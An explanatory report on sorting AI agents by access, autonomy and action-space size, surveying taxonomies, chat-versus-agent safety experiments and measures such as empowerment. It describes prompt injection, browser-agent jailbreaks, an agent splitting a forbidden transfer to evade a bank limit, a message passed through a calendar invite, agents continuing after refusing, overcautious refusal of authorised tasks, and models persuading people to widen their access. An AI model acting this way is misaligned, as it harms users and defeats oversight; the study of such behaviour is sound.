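# Classifying AI Agents by Environment Access and Action Space

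## What does it mean to classify an AI agent by its access?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions in an environment over several steps, usually by calling tools. Classifying agents by access means sorting them by what they can observe and what they can change, regardless of which model they use. An agent that searches a company's document library and one that runs commands on the company's servers belong to different classes, even if both use the same model.

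Specialists have not settled on one definition of "agent", as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but the definitions in use overlap heavily. In October 2026, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It describes "SI agents" (super intelligence agents) as systems that take in information from an environment and act on it autonomously in pursuit of a set goal.

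### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It can draft an email, but it has no means of sending one. A program that surrounds the model, called the harness, supplies the means. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, a coding agent from the AI developer OpenAI:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, with a name, a description and the accepted inputs for each.
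2. The model processes the prompt and outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a request to run the command that lists the files in a folder.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a message for the user in place of a tool call.

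A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, condenses the cycle to "plan, act, observe" and counts a system without this loop as a prompt or a workflow, not an agent. The loop also makes it necessary to describe an agent's access. Each result can change the next action, so nobody writes out the sequence in advance, and an operator who wants to know what an agent might do has to look at everything it can access.

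### Tools, permissions and sandboxes

A *tool* is a function the agent can call to read, compute or change something outside the model. Bolin's sample list of tools for Codex includes a weather tool that accepts a latitude and longitude, and a tool that accepts any command for the shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. The *environment* is everything the agent can observe or affect, including files, programs, networks, people and physical things. The *action space* is the set of actions the agent can take in its environment. A *permission* is a rule that allows or forbids a particular use of something available to the agent. For example, a rule might let a mail tool read the inbox but not delete messages. *Capability* is what the model could do if it had the necessary access, regardless of the access it has.

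Tool names are a poor guide to an agent's action space. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive by three routes: a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code execution tool with an access token. Removing the Drive tool closes only one of these routes. Anthropic (2026) gives another example in a submission to the US government, in which an agent without email access finds that it can pass a message to someone by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent stays within its permissions, since the user gave it access to the calendar.

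A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. It may not cover everything the agent does. The sandbox in Codex, for example, applies only to the built-in shell tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to agents, run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits, as Bolin notes.

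*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. It works because the harness, as part of the agent's loop, puts the text of a web page or document into the same prompt as the user's request, and because, according to Anthropic, the model cannot reliably distinguish legitimate tool output from instructions an attacker has planted in it. The user typically never sees the planted text.

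NIST, NSA and CISA apply the old security rule of least privilege to AI agents. Under this rule, an agent should have access only to the information, systems and tools its intended tasks require.

### One model in four configurations

Suppose a person with a mailbox and a laptop sets up the same model in four ways, each adding to the one before.

- **Configuration A** reads the mailbox and answers the owner in text.
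- **Configuration B** also searches the web.
- **Configuration C** also sends mail from the owner's address.
- **Configuration D** also has a shell on the owner's laptop.

The owner then asks each agent to deal with the invitation to the conference in Lisbon. A returns a summary of the invitation and its deadline. B can add flight times and the price of a hotel. C can accept the invitation, and the organisers will have the reply before the owner has seen it. D can change a figure in the travel budget stored on the laptop, and can write and run a small program to do anything else the owner's user account allows. The model is equally skilled in all four cases, but its access determines how much it can do with that skill.

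### The axes of access

A read-only agent is designed to observe without changing anything. In IMDA's example, an agent that can only query a database cannot damage its records, but an agent with write access can. Configuration A is read-only, while C is not. Reading still carries risks because private information passes through the agent, but a read-only agent needs another channel to act on what it has read.

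**Trusted or untrusted environment.** This distinction depends on who can put material in front of the agent. IMDA places agents on a range from those confined to a knowledge base that the organisation's own teams maintain to those that read the open web, where anyone may have planted a prompt injection. IMDA also grades the systems on which an agent acts, from sandboxes through internal systems to external services. An agent can rank differently on the two scales, for example if it reads the entire web but writes only to a scratch folder in a sandbox.

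An agent's tools can be narrow or general-purpose. A narrow tool performs a fixed function in a constrained environment, while a general-purpose tool, such as a browser or a shell, gives the agent access to a wide one. Stein, who sorted about 177,000 published agent tools, gives an example of each among tools for action. One sends cryptocurrency through the exchange Coinbase, and the other operates a computer by mouse clicks. This distinction does not capture how much harm a tool can do. The cryptocurrency tool is very narrow, but one mistaken call to it can cost a great deal of money.

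**One application or the whole computer.** An agent inside a spreadsheet program can work on the cells of the open document. A *computer-use agent* controls the screen, mouse and keyboard, so IMDA observes that it can do whatever a person could do at the same machine, without needing a tool built for each program. This axis correlates fairly closely with tool generality, though a macro language can be very flexible and still be limited to a single document.

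**Digital or physical.** Most agents change only data. NIST's physical examples are a robotic arm, laboratory tools in a factory setting and a robot in an open environment, and Stein mentions tools that steer drones. A digital action can also have physical consequences later, when a person or a machine acts on the altered data.

**Reversible or irreversible.** IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them after an error, with one that emails people outside the organisation. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) argue that an action is fully reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state completely, the party responsible for the repair already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. An edit to a private file can meet all three conditions if a saved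 copy exists. A public message that people have read fails the last one even if it is deleted, because the readers still know what it contained. In the mailbox example, C's reply to the conference organisers is irreversible in this strict sense once it arrives, even if unopened, although a polite second email might repair most of the damage.

An agent's position on one axis does not determine its position on the others. A mail tool is narrow and digital, but its effects are among the hardest to reverse. A shell in a disposable sandbox is as general as tools get, but the operator can erase everything it did by deleting the sandbox.

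### The NIST and CAISI taxonomies

The best-known attempt to put some of these distinctions into a table came from NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, in August 2025. (CAISI was then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) That January, they had held a workshop with about 140 experts on how to describe the tools agents use. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* lists seven approaches participants raised: by function, access pattern, risk, reliability, modality (whether the agent uses the tool through text, robot commands or something else), ease of monitoring and autonomy. The participants did not choose among these, though some thought cross-classifying tools by several of them was promising for future work. NIST then worked out two taxonomies as examples.

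The first sorts tools by what they enable a model to do.

| Purpose | Types of tool | Some of NIST's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internal database, internet search, voice, physical world |
| Reasoning | Planning; analysis; resource management | Task decomposition; calculators and simulations; memory |
| Action | Authentication; computer use; running code; software extensions; physical extensions; human interaction; agent interaction | Login or wallet; website interactions; code interpreter; calendar; robotic arm; phone calls; sub-agents |

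Classifying an agent by its tools describes its components, so a developer can tell a customer that a product has a calendar tool and no code interpreter. The list of tools does not by itself show what the finished agent can access, because that also depends on details such as whose account a login tool opens. NIST adds that tools of the same type may be more or less constrained.

The second taxonomy deals with those constraints and comes closer to classifying agents. It combines what the tools permit with whether the environment is trusted, and gives a familiar kind of agent for each of the six combinations.

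| Environment | Read only | (Constrained) write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | RAG | Application-specific GUI or API use | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant passages from a document collection and adds them to the model's prompt. A GUI is the graphical interface a person would click on, and an API lets one program make requests of another. A repository holds a software project's code. Deep research agents search the web at length and write a report. The middle column covers agents whose write access has been restricted, either by giving them tools with limited functions or by limiting a tool, such as code execution, that could otherwise do almost anything.

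The four mailbox configurations all belong in the bottom row, for untrusted input, because anyone who knows the address can put text into a mailbox. A only reads its owner's mail, so it goes in the read-only cell with deep research. If the mail system admitted only messages from trusted colleagues, A would move up to the trusted row, next to RAG. B goes in the same cell as A. C belongs under constrained write, beside browser use, because it can change things only by calling a function that sends mail. D belongs with computer use, because its shell on the laptop can alter any file that the owner can.

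Placing these agents in the grid shows how coarse it is. A and B fall in the same cell, although B sends search queries to an outside server and A sends answers only to its owner. C's access is "constrained" in the sense that its tool does only one thing, but the emails it sends can go to anyone in the world and commit the owner to a contract. The grid doesn't account for physical effects or reversibility. NIST suggests that users add finer gradations of write permission and trust, and offers the grid as a starting point for risk assessments that also draw on knowledge of the particular deployment.

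### Access and autonomy

Autonomy is separate from access, though everyday talk about "powerful agents" tends to conflate them. Access is the set of actions available to an agent, while autonomy is how far it proceeds without a person, which in practice means how often someone must approve a step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published in 2025 by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently of the agent's capability and environment. It grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its clearest example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which can run all day in the background without supervision and so has high autonomy but almost no access.

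IMDA draws the same distinction using four versions of a software engineering agent. With a small action space and little autonomy, the agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open any of them. With the same action space and more autonomy, it can search and read every file unprompted but cannot write or go online. With a large action space and little autonomy, it browses the web and modifies files, but a person approves each step or it follows a fixed procedure. With a large action space and more autonomy, it browses, writes code, tests it and deploys it by itself.

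Some products also make this separation. Codex, for example, has one setting for the sandbox and another for the approval mode, and a user can change either during a session.

C therefore has the same access to the mailbox whether or not its owner must approve each outgoing message. Approval makes a bad email less likely if the owner reads the drafts, but IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to approve what a machine proposes without checking it. C has the sending tool in either case, so switching approvals off does not change what C can reach.

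## Is access a separate source of risk from model capability?

The harm an AI agent can do depends on its model's capabilities and tendencies and on the access the agent has. Sorting agents by access is worthwhile only if access is a separate source of risk. If testing the model revealed all of the risk, an operator would have no reason to distinguish configuration A of the mailbox agent, which only reads, from configuration D, which has a shell.

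### Capability, propensity and affordance

The most detailed account of these factors comes from Apollo Research, a London organisation that works on auditing AI systems. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines an *affordance* as a resource or opportunity in the environment that lets a system influence the world, such as internet access. The term covers more than tools, including how many people use the system and whether filters screen its inputs. A *propensity* is a tendency to show one behaviour rather than another. For example, a model that could write discriminatory text but usually politely refuses has a propensity not to write it.

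They then divide capabilities into three sets:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do with any conceivable affordances.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has in its present setting.
- **Reachable capabilities** are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from where it stands.

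A model in cold storage, not loaded onto a computer, has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but not the contextual or reachable one. OpenAI's GPT-4 is an example of reachable capability because it might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could, with a browser, find a calculator site and get the right answer.

In the mailbox example, writing a script that alters the travel budget is an absolute capability of the model in all four configurations, but a contextual capability only in D. C might still get the same result by emailing a script to the owner's colleague with a plausible request to run it. Even A could print the script in its answer and suggest that the owner run it.

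Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and available affordances "orthogonal". Giving a system more affordances expands what it can do now and what it can reach, without changing its absolute capabilities. They therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances.

Writers use "capability" and "affordance" inconsistently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, defines capabilities as the actions a system can execute autonomously with the tools and resources it has, such as running code or searching the internet. It reserves "affordances" for the system's components and design. Its claim that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier is therefore largely about access. The rest of this text follows Apollo's usage. A capability belongs to the model, an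 affordance is something available to the model, and access means the affordances together with the permissions that limit them.

### Access as a lever

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo, turn this distinction into practical advice in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Loss of control means, roughly, that people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. They call capabilities and propensities "intrinsic" factors and argue that the role of these factors is currently too poorly understood to build on. They concentrate instead on "extrinsic" factors, which are the system's deployment setting, affordances and permissions. They advise operators to ask whether the task needs each affordance, consider every action it would enable, and then narrow it with permissions. For configuration C, this might mean letting the agent write only to people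 in the owner's address book.

Limiting an agent's access is appealing because an operator can withdraw a password in a minute and know what the agent has lost. Training a bad tendency out of a model takes longer, and the operator cannot be as sure of the result.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, that the danger comes from a combination of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Their extreme example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. If danger requires all three, reducing any one of them helps, and they suggest narrowing a system's knowledge, limiting the scope of its actions or shortening the period over which it can plan. Affordances are hard to eliminate in practice. As they point out, even a sandboxed system has some, because it can interact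 with its human operators.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also has three factors, but they are autonomy, generality and intelligence. A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would have high autonomy and intelligence but pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it could only drive. The Consensus counts limits on an agent's ability to influence the world as limits on autonomy, so its term "limited autonomy" covers much of what "limited access" means here.

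### Experiments that hold the model fixed

Records of agents already in use are a poor test of whether access adds risk separately from capability. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen access as capability grows, so the two would tend to rise together. A better test keeps the model the same and changes its access.

Early tests compared chatbots with browser agents. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) used 100 harmful requests, each written in a chat version and a browser version. The chat version might ask for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version would ask the agent to write that email to a particular address. Most of the websites were mock-ups. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. Across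 eight models, browser agents attempted between 10% and 74%. Refusals fell least in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1.

A browser agent's prompt is much longer than a chat message, so Kumar and colleagues also put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) in front of the chat requests. Only Google's Gemini then complied more often, which suggests that length alone did not cause the difference between the browser and chat results. The comparison is still imperfect because the browser requests contained details the chat requests lacked, and GPT-4o, which judged the outcomes, made errors in both directions. A peer-reviewed version appeared as *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025).

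Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, took the comparison apart. They gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each. The chatbot refused all 30 attempts. The web agent refused outright in 53% of runs and completed the harmful task in 33%. They then built the agent up from the chatbot, one component at a time:

1. Putting the user's goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation, lowered outright refusals from 100% to 93%.
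2. With the goal there, having the model produce its actions step by step lowered them to 73%.
3. Adding the "event stream", which contains the page the agent is viewing and a history of its actions, lowered them to 53%.

Adding a description of the available actions to the plain chatbot had no effect. The model could not interact with a browser until the event stream was added. Eight of the 14 lost refusals occurred before then, so they came from how the harness presented the task. With only 30 runs per version, the exact shares are uncertain, but it is hard to attribute the whole gap to access.

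Chiang and colleagues also moved the agent from mock-up sites to real ones. Outright refusals fell further, to 10%, but the share of harmful tasks it completed also fell, from 33% to 3%, apparently because real pages were too complicated for the agent to navigate. Its limited capability seems to have reduced the harm it did with its access, even though it refused less often.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, aimed to keep prompts identical while varying whether models had tools. They told two openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, that a simulated bank prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger payments to avoid the limit. In one condition the models had no tools. In the others they could make transfers, and the bank either let violations through or blocked them. Llama gave no rule-breaking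 answers in text, but with tools it broke or tried to break the rules on 63% of plain requests and 85% of those that described the transfer ambiguously, for example as an internal adjustment. Mistral's figures were 0% and 76%. In one case a chatbot refused to move $2,000, while the agent proposed and made two $1,000 transfers.

The experiment isolates access less cleanly than these numbers suggest. A model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the rate in that condition had to be zero. The fairer baseline is how often the models gave bad advice without tools. Mistral did so in up to 18% of text-only cases, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant. Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking hides misbehaviour. They cite requests requiring arithmetic, where Llama attempted violations 82% of the time when the bank blocked them and completed them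 41% of the time when it did not. Blocking cannot explain the difference, because nothing was blocked in the second setting.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the gap in a way that removes differences in how often models refuse in chat. They wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and defined 20 forbidden actions that a program could detect, such as calling a tool without the required approval. Their main measure, conditioned divergence, is:

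conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available) ÷ (all requests refused in chat)

Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat but made an unsafe tool call on about 150 (52%) of those 289.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Harmful requests refused in chat | Conditioned divergence |
|---|---|---|
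| Qwen3 (14) | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral (7) | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 63% | 13% |
| Command R (7) | 67% | 10% |

Neither a model's size nor its refusals in chat predict the gap. Compared with a neutral prompt, a system prompt with safety reminders cut Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%. The tools stayed the same, so these reductions came from changing the models' propensities. Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring the signal removed only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

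They concede that prompt wording is an important confound, because the prompts with tools named those tools and the chat prompts did not. Their setup also recorded the call a model would have made but did not execute it.

Agents sometimes apologise, say they cannot help, and then carry on with the task in the same run, as both Kumar and colleagues and Chiang and colleagues observed. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) introduces a benchmark to count such cases. In a related result, Saha and colleagues found that wrapping a model in a code agent made jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) succeed 1.6 times as often on average, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025).

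In all of these comparisons, turning a chatbot into an agent changes its prompt, task and access together. Narrower experiments start with an agent and change only what it is allowed to do. In *OverAct* (2026), the number of tool calls beyond what the user had asked for grew roughly in proportion to the number of extra tools on the agent's permission list, while the share of tasks completed stayed about the same.

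*ToolFence* (2026) covers permissions within a single tool. With Llama 3.3 70B under a mixture of attacks, removing the checks on sensitive arguments (the details an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a payment's recipient) raised the attackers' success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. The agent's useful work under attack barely changed, from 44.3% to 45.0%. The model and its list of tools were the same in both cases. In the mailbox example, two versions of C could therefore carry quite different risks if one could write to anybody and the other only to approved addresses.

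*ToolFence* varies what the surrounding system lets through. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes a test that varies the tool's signature, the list of inputs it accepts. An agent works for one hotel and can reach a shared database only through a tool. One version of the tool has no input for naming a hotel, so the agent cannot use it to request another hotel's records. The experimenters read leaks from the tool server's log, not the agent's own account, and record attempts separately to distinguish an agent that declined to look from one that tried and failed.

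Most of the models in the chat-versus-agent tests are old or small, and newer ones can fail in the opposite way, by not completing tasks they are authorised to do. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and Huang, 2026) tested 17 combinations of model and harness on authorised and unauthorised actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. The large gaps found in GPT-4o are therefore not reliable estimates for current models.

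### A worked example with invented numbers

The harm a model can cause depends on its access, even if it rarely misbehaves. Suppose the mailbox agent attempts something harmful in one of every 1,000 tasks, whatever its configuration, and every attempt succeeds. The expected harm is the number of tasks times the rate of harmful attempts times the average harm per attempt. The figures below are invented for illustration.

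| Configuration | Bad attempts per 1,000 tasks | What a typical bad attempt does | Average cost of each | Expected cost per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reads mail) | 1 | Misleads the owner about a deadline | $10 | $10 |
| C (also searches the web and sends mail) | 1 | Commits the owner to an unwanted booking | $400 | $400 |
| D (also has a shell) | 1 | Destroys files or exposes saved passwords | $5,000 | $5,000 |

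The same model, misbehaving equally often, has an expected cost 500 times as high in D as in A. Replacing it with a model that misbehaves a tenth as often would reduce D's expected cost to $500. Keeping the original model but removing the shell would reduce it to $400. In this example, removing the shell saves slightly more, but the owner also loses everything useful the shell could do.

### Stronger models get more out of the same access

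The calculation assumes that the rate of bad attempts is the same in every configuration and that access alone sets the cost of each attempt. Neither assumption holds exactly. The *OverAct* result suggests that agents with extra tools take more unrequested actions. If the rate of bad attempts in D were three times as high as assumed, D's expected cost would be $15,000.

The second assumption is more damaging to the idea that access and capability are separate. A weak model with a shell might delete a folder by accident, while a strong one could find the owner's saved passwords and work out which accounts they open. If a more capable model raises the average cost of a bad attempt from $10 to $12 in A and from $5,000 to $20,000 in D, the upgrade adds $2 per 1,000 tasks in A and $15,000 in D. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.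 The account by Bengio and colleagues also implies an interaction, because if danger needs both intelligence and affordances, extra intelligence is harmless in a system that cannot act.

Greater capability can also make access matter less. In the GPT-4 example, a calculator site makes up for a missing skill, and a model that could already add large numbers would gain nothing from it. A more capable model may also make fewer mistakes, in which case accidents become less frequent but each deliberate misuse does more harm. The access class alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the combined effect raises or lowers risk.

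A stronger model might also widen its own access. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a system that researchers can reach only by typing into a terminal. If it were capable enough, it might persuade them to connect it to the internet, so its small set of contextual capabilities would hide a dangerously large set of reachable ones. They add that powerful systems are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves out, and conclude that capability and affordances may become positively correlated at high levels of capability. Stix and colleagues advise operators to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances and permissions. Both papers describe how models could gain access, but neither measures how often this would happen.

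In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that identical models can pose different risks depending on their access, but reject a universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access, because the factors that matter depend on how the harm would come about. For example, a malicious person can do severe damage through a system with little autonomy. Their caution applies to the table above. It covers bad attempts that originate with the agent, so it would give the wrong answer if an owner deliberately used D to attack someone else.

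### In what sense access is independent

Access and capability are "orthogonal" in the sense that an operator can change an agent's access without changing its model, and vice versa, as in the four mailbox configurations. This does not imply that access and capability are uncorrelated among agents in use, or that an operator can score each separately and add the scores.

The ordering of nested configurations also holds despite the interaction objection. Let K(m, F) be the contextual capabilities of a model *m* with a set of affordances *F*. If F₁ is contained in F₂, then K(m, F₁) is contained in K(m, F₂), because an agent can always leave its extra tools unused. Whichever model the owner installs, D can therefore do everything C can, C everything B can, and B everything A can, provided that the agent's access does not change while it works. The size of each step depends on the model. The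 shell in D adds little for a model that cannot program, but for one that can find and exploit security flaws, it may add more than all the other tools combined.

This ordering ranks agents by what they could do, not by how much harm they are likely to cause. A calculator gives an agent an extra affordance but may well make it safer by preventing wrong sums. The ordering also cannot rank two agents when each has affordances the other lacks, such as one that can send mail and one that can move a robotic arm. Ranking those requires a judgement about the model, the people nearby and how bad particular mistakes would be. An owner who upgrades the model in D can keep the same access class, but has to re-estimate how much harm the agent could do with the shell.

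## How can the size and reversibility of an action space be measured?

Configuration D of the mailbox agent can do everything C can do and more, but knowing this isn't enough to determine how much more, or to compare a mail tool with a robotic arm. Both tasks require measuring the *size* of an action space, meaning how many different outcomes the agent can bring about, and its *reversibility*, meaning whether anyone can restore what the agent changed.

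### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a graded scale. They describe agents by autonomy, goal complexity, generality and *efficacy*, which is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it. Efficacy depends partly on how much the agent can change:

- **Observation only:** the agent changes nothing.
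- **Constrained:** the agent has few actions, or its actions have limited effects that are usually local and temporary.
- **Intermediate:** the agent can make substantial and lasting changes.
- **Comprehensive:** the agent can reshape its environment in many respects and comes close to full control.

The score also depends on where the agent acts. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operator can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret and act on its output. In a physical environment, it handles objects without human help. Combining the type of environment with the rest of the measure gives six possible scores.

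| Environment | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

An agent that only observes always scores E.0. Otherwise, the score rises by one point for each step up in impact and each step towards the physical world. A tightly limited robot therefore scores the same as an agent in near-total control of a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give E.1 to the Go-playing program AlphaGo, E.2 to ChatGPT-3.5, E.3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and E.4 to a Waymo self-driving car. They regard the scores as rough judgements made in advance, and suggest speed, scale and reversibility as possible further dimensions.

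The mailbox agents are hard to place on the environment scale. Configuration A only reads mail, which suggests E.0, but ChatGPT-3.5 also only produces text and scores E.2 because its answers influence the people who read them. D's shell fits none of the three environments well, because deleting a file on a real laptop is not a simulation, involves no human intermediary and moves no tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the tool-using Claude mainly in the mediated environment, but acknowledge that it can also act more directly through API calls. By that precedent, D scores about E.3.

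The impact levels also use one score for both how many actions an agent has and how long their effects last, so the score cannot convey both. Suppose an agent's only tool is a button that deletes a company's database. Having only one action fits "constrained", but the deletion may be permanent, which fits "intermediate".

### Empowerment as a measure of size

In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring an agent's control by its *empowerment*. Klyubin and colleagues introduced this measure in 2005 as a drive that an artificial agent could follow without a specific task. Salge, Glackin and Polani illustrate the idea in *Empowerment* (2013) with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it gives them an extra option.

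Formally, empowerment is the *channel capacity* from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Suppose one person chose the agent's actions to spell out a message, and another person could see only what the agent's sensors registered afterwards. Empowerment is the largest number of bits they could reliably communicate this way on each use. In symbols:

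empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is the later sensor reading. H(S) is the uncertainty about that reading without knowing the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Empowerment measures access rather than capability because the maximum covers every possible rule p(a) for choosing actions, so the result does not depend on how the agent actually behaves or how skilled its model is.

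In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, H(S | A) is zero, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues first used a maze in which the agent could step in four directions or stay put, and sensed only its location. Away from walls, it can reach 5 squares in one step (2.3 bits) and 13 in two (3.7 bits). There are 25 two-step sequences, but many end on the same square, and empowerment counts only the distinct squares reached. Similarly, giving a chatbot a second tool that does the same thing as its first does not enlarge its action space.

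Now compare two agents, counting the states of the environment that each can reach:

- **Three light switches.** The agent can flip one switch per step or wait. It can reach 4 arrangements of the lights in one step, 7 in two and all 8 in three. Its empowerment over three steps is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
- **One delete button.** The agent can press the button or wait. The database either exists or does not, so the agent has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, however many steps it takes.

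These figures depart from the original definition, which counts sensor readings. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) provides a precedent: it defines the sensor as a selection of the parts of the environment that matter and allows it to cover the full state.

Whether one counts sensor readings or environment states matters for agents that only read. The original definition counts sensor readings, so any agent that chooses what to read has empowerment above zero. Suppose A can open any one of eight different emails. Its choice determines which text enters its prompt next, so it can reach eight sensor readings and has 3 bits, as many as the agent with the light switches. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel remark that the empowerment of agents that only read approaches zero because they cannot modify their environment. This is wrong for A under the original definition,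 but it holds if one counts environment states, because the mailbox is the same whichever email A opens, and log₂ 1 = 0.

Sensor readings can also miss real effects. An agent's influence adds to its empowerment only if the agent can observe it (*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, 2021). If C sends an email and never learns what the recipient did, the recipient's actions add nothing to C's score. Environment states are the better basis for sorting agents by what they could do to the world, although someone then has to decide which states count as different.

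Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also put empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1 and call anything from 0.67 upwards comprehensive impact, but empowerment can exceed 1. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives its upper limit as the number of steps times log₂ of the number of actions available at each step. Dividing by this limit would produce a score between 0 and 1, but the score would not be useful. Over a single step, the light switches would score 2 ÷ 2 = 1 and the delete button 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so both agents would have "comprehensive" impact.

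Unreliable actions lower empowerment, which can make it a misleading measure of risk. If the delete button works only half the time, the worst outcome is as bad as before, but the agent's empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.32 because the state of the database no longer reliably shows whether the agent pressed the button.

Bits also don't measure how much each outcome matters. An agent that can overwrite a 1,000-byte scratch file can produce 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different files, which gives it 8,000 bits, compared with 1 bit for the delete button. For a real agent, the outcomes can't even be counted. A 100-character shell command drawn from 95 printable characters has an upper limit of about 657 bits, but most such strings only produce an error message, and nobody can list the distinct effects of the rest.

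### Relative reachability as a measure of reversibility

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to train agents that avoid needless damage. A robot carrying a box across a room should walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Because a ban on irreversible actions would prevent the omelette, the method subtracts a penalty for irreversible effects from the agent's reward. The agent then takes irreversible actions only when the reward for the task outweighs the penalty.

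The penalty starts from how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach y from x when it follows policy π, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever getting from x to y. The penalty for being in state s, when the agent could have been in a baseline state s′, is then:

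d(s; s′) = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each of the |S| possible states x, the formula takes the loss in reachability, ignores any gain, and averages the results. With γ = 1, the two example agents come out as follows:

- **Three light switches.** The agent can reach all eight arrangements from any other, so R is always 1 and flipping a switch costs 0.
- **One delete button.** Before the deletion, the agent can reach both states, "database exists" and "database gone". Afterwards it can reach only the second. The penalty is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

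Lowering γ adds a penalty for changes that take time to undo. With γ = 0.9, flipping one light switch has a penalty of about 0.045, because some arrangements now take one more step to reach, while the deletion still has a penalty of 0.5.

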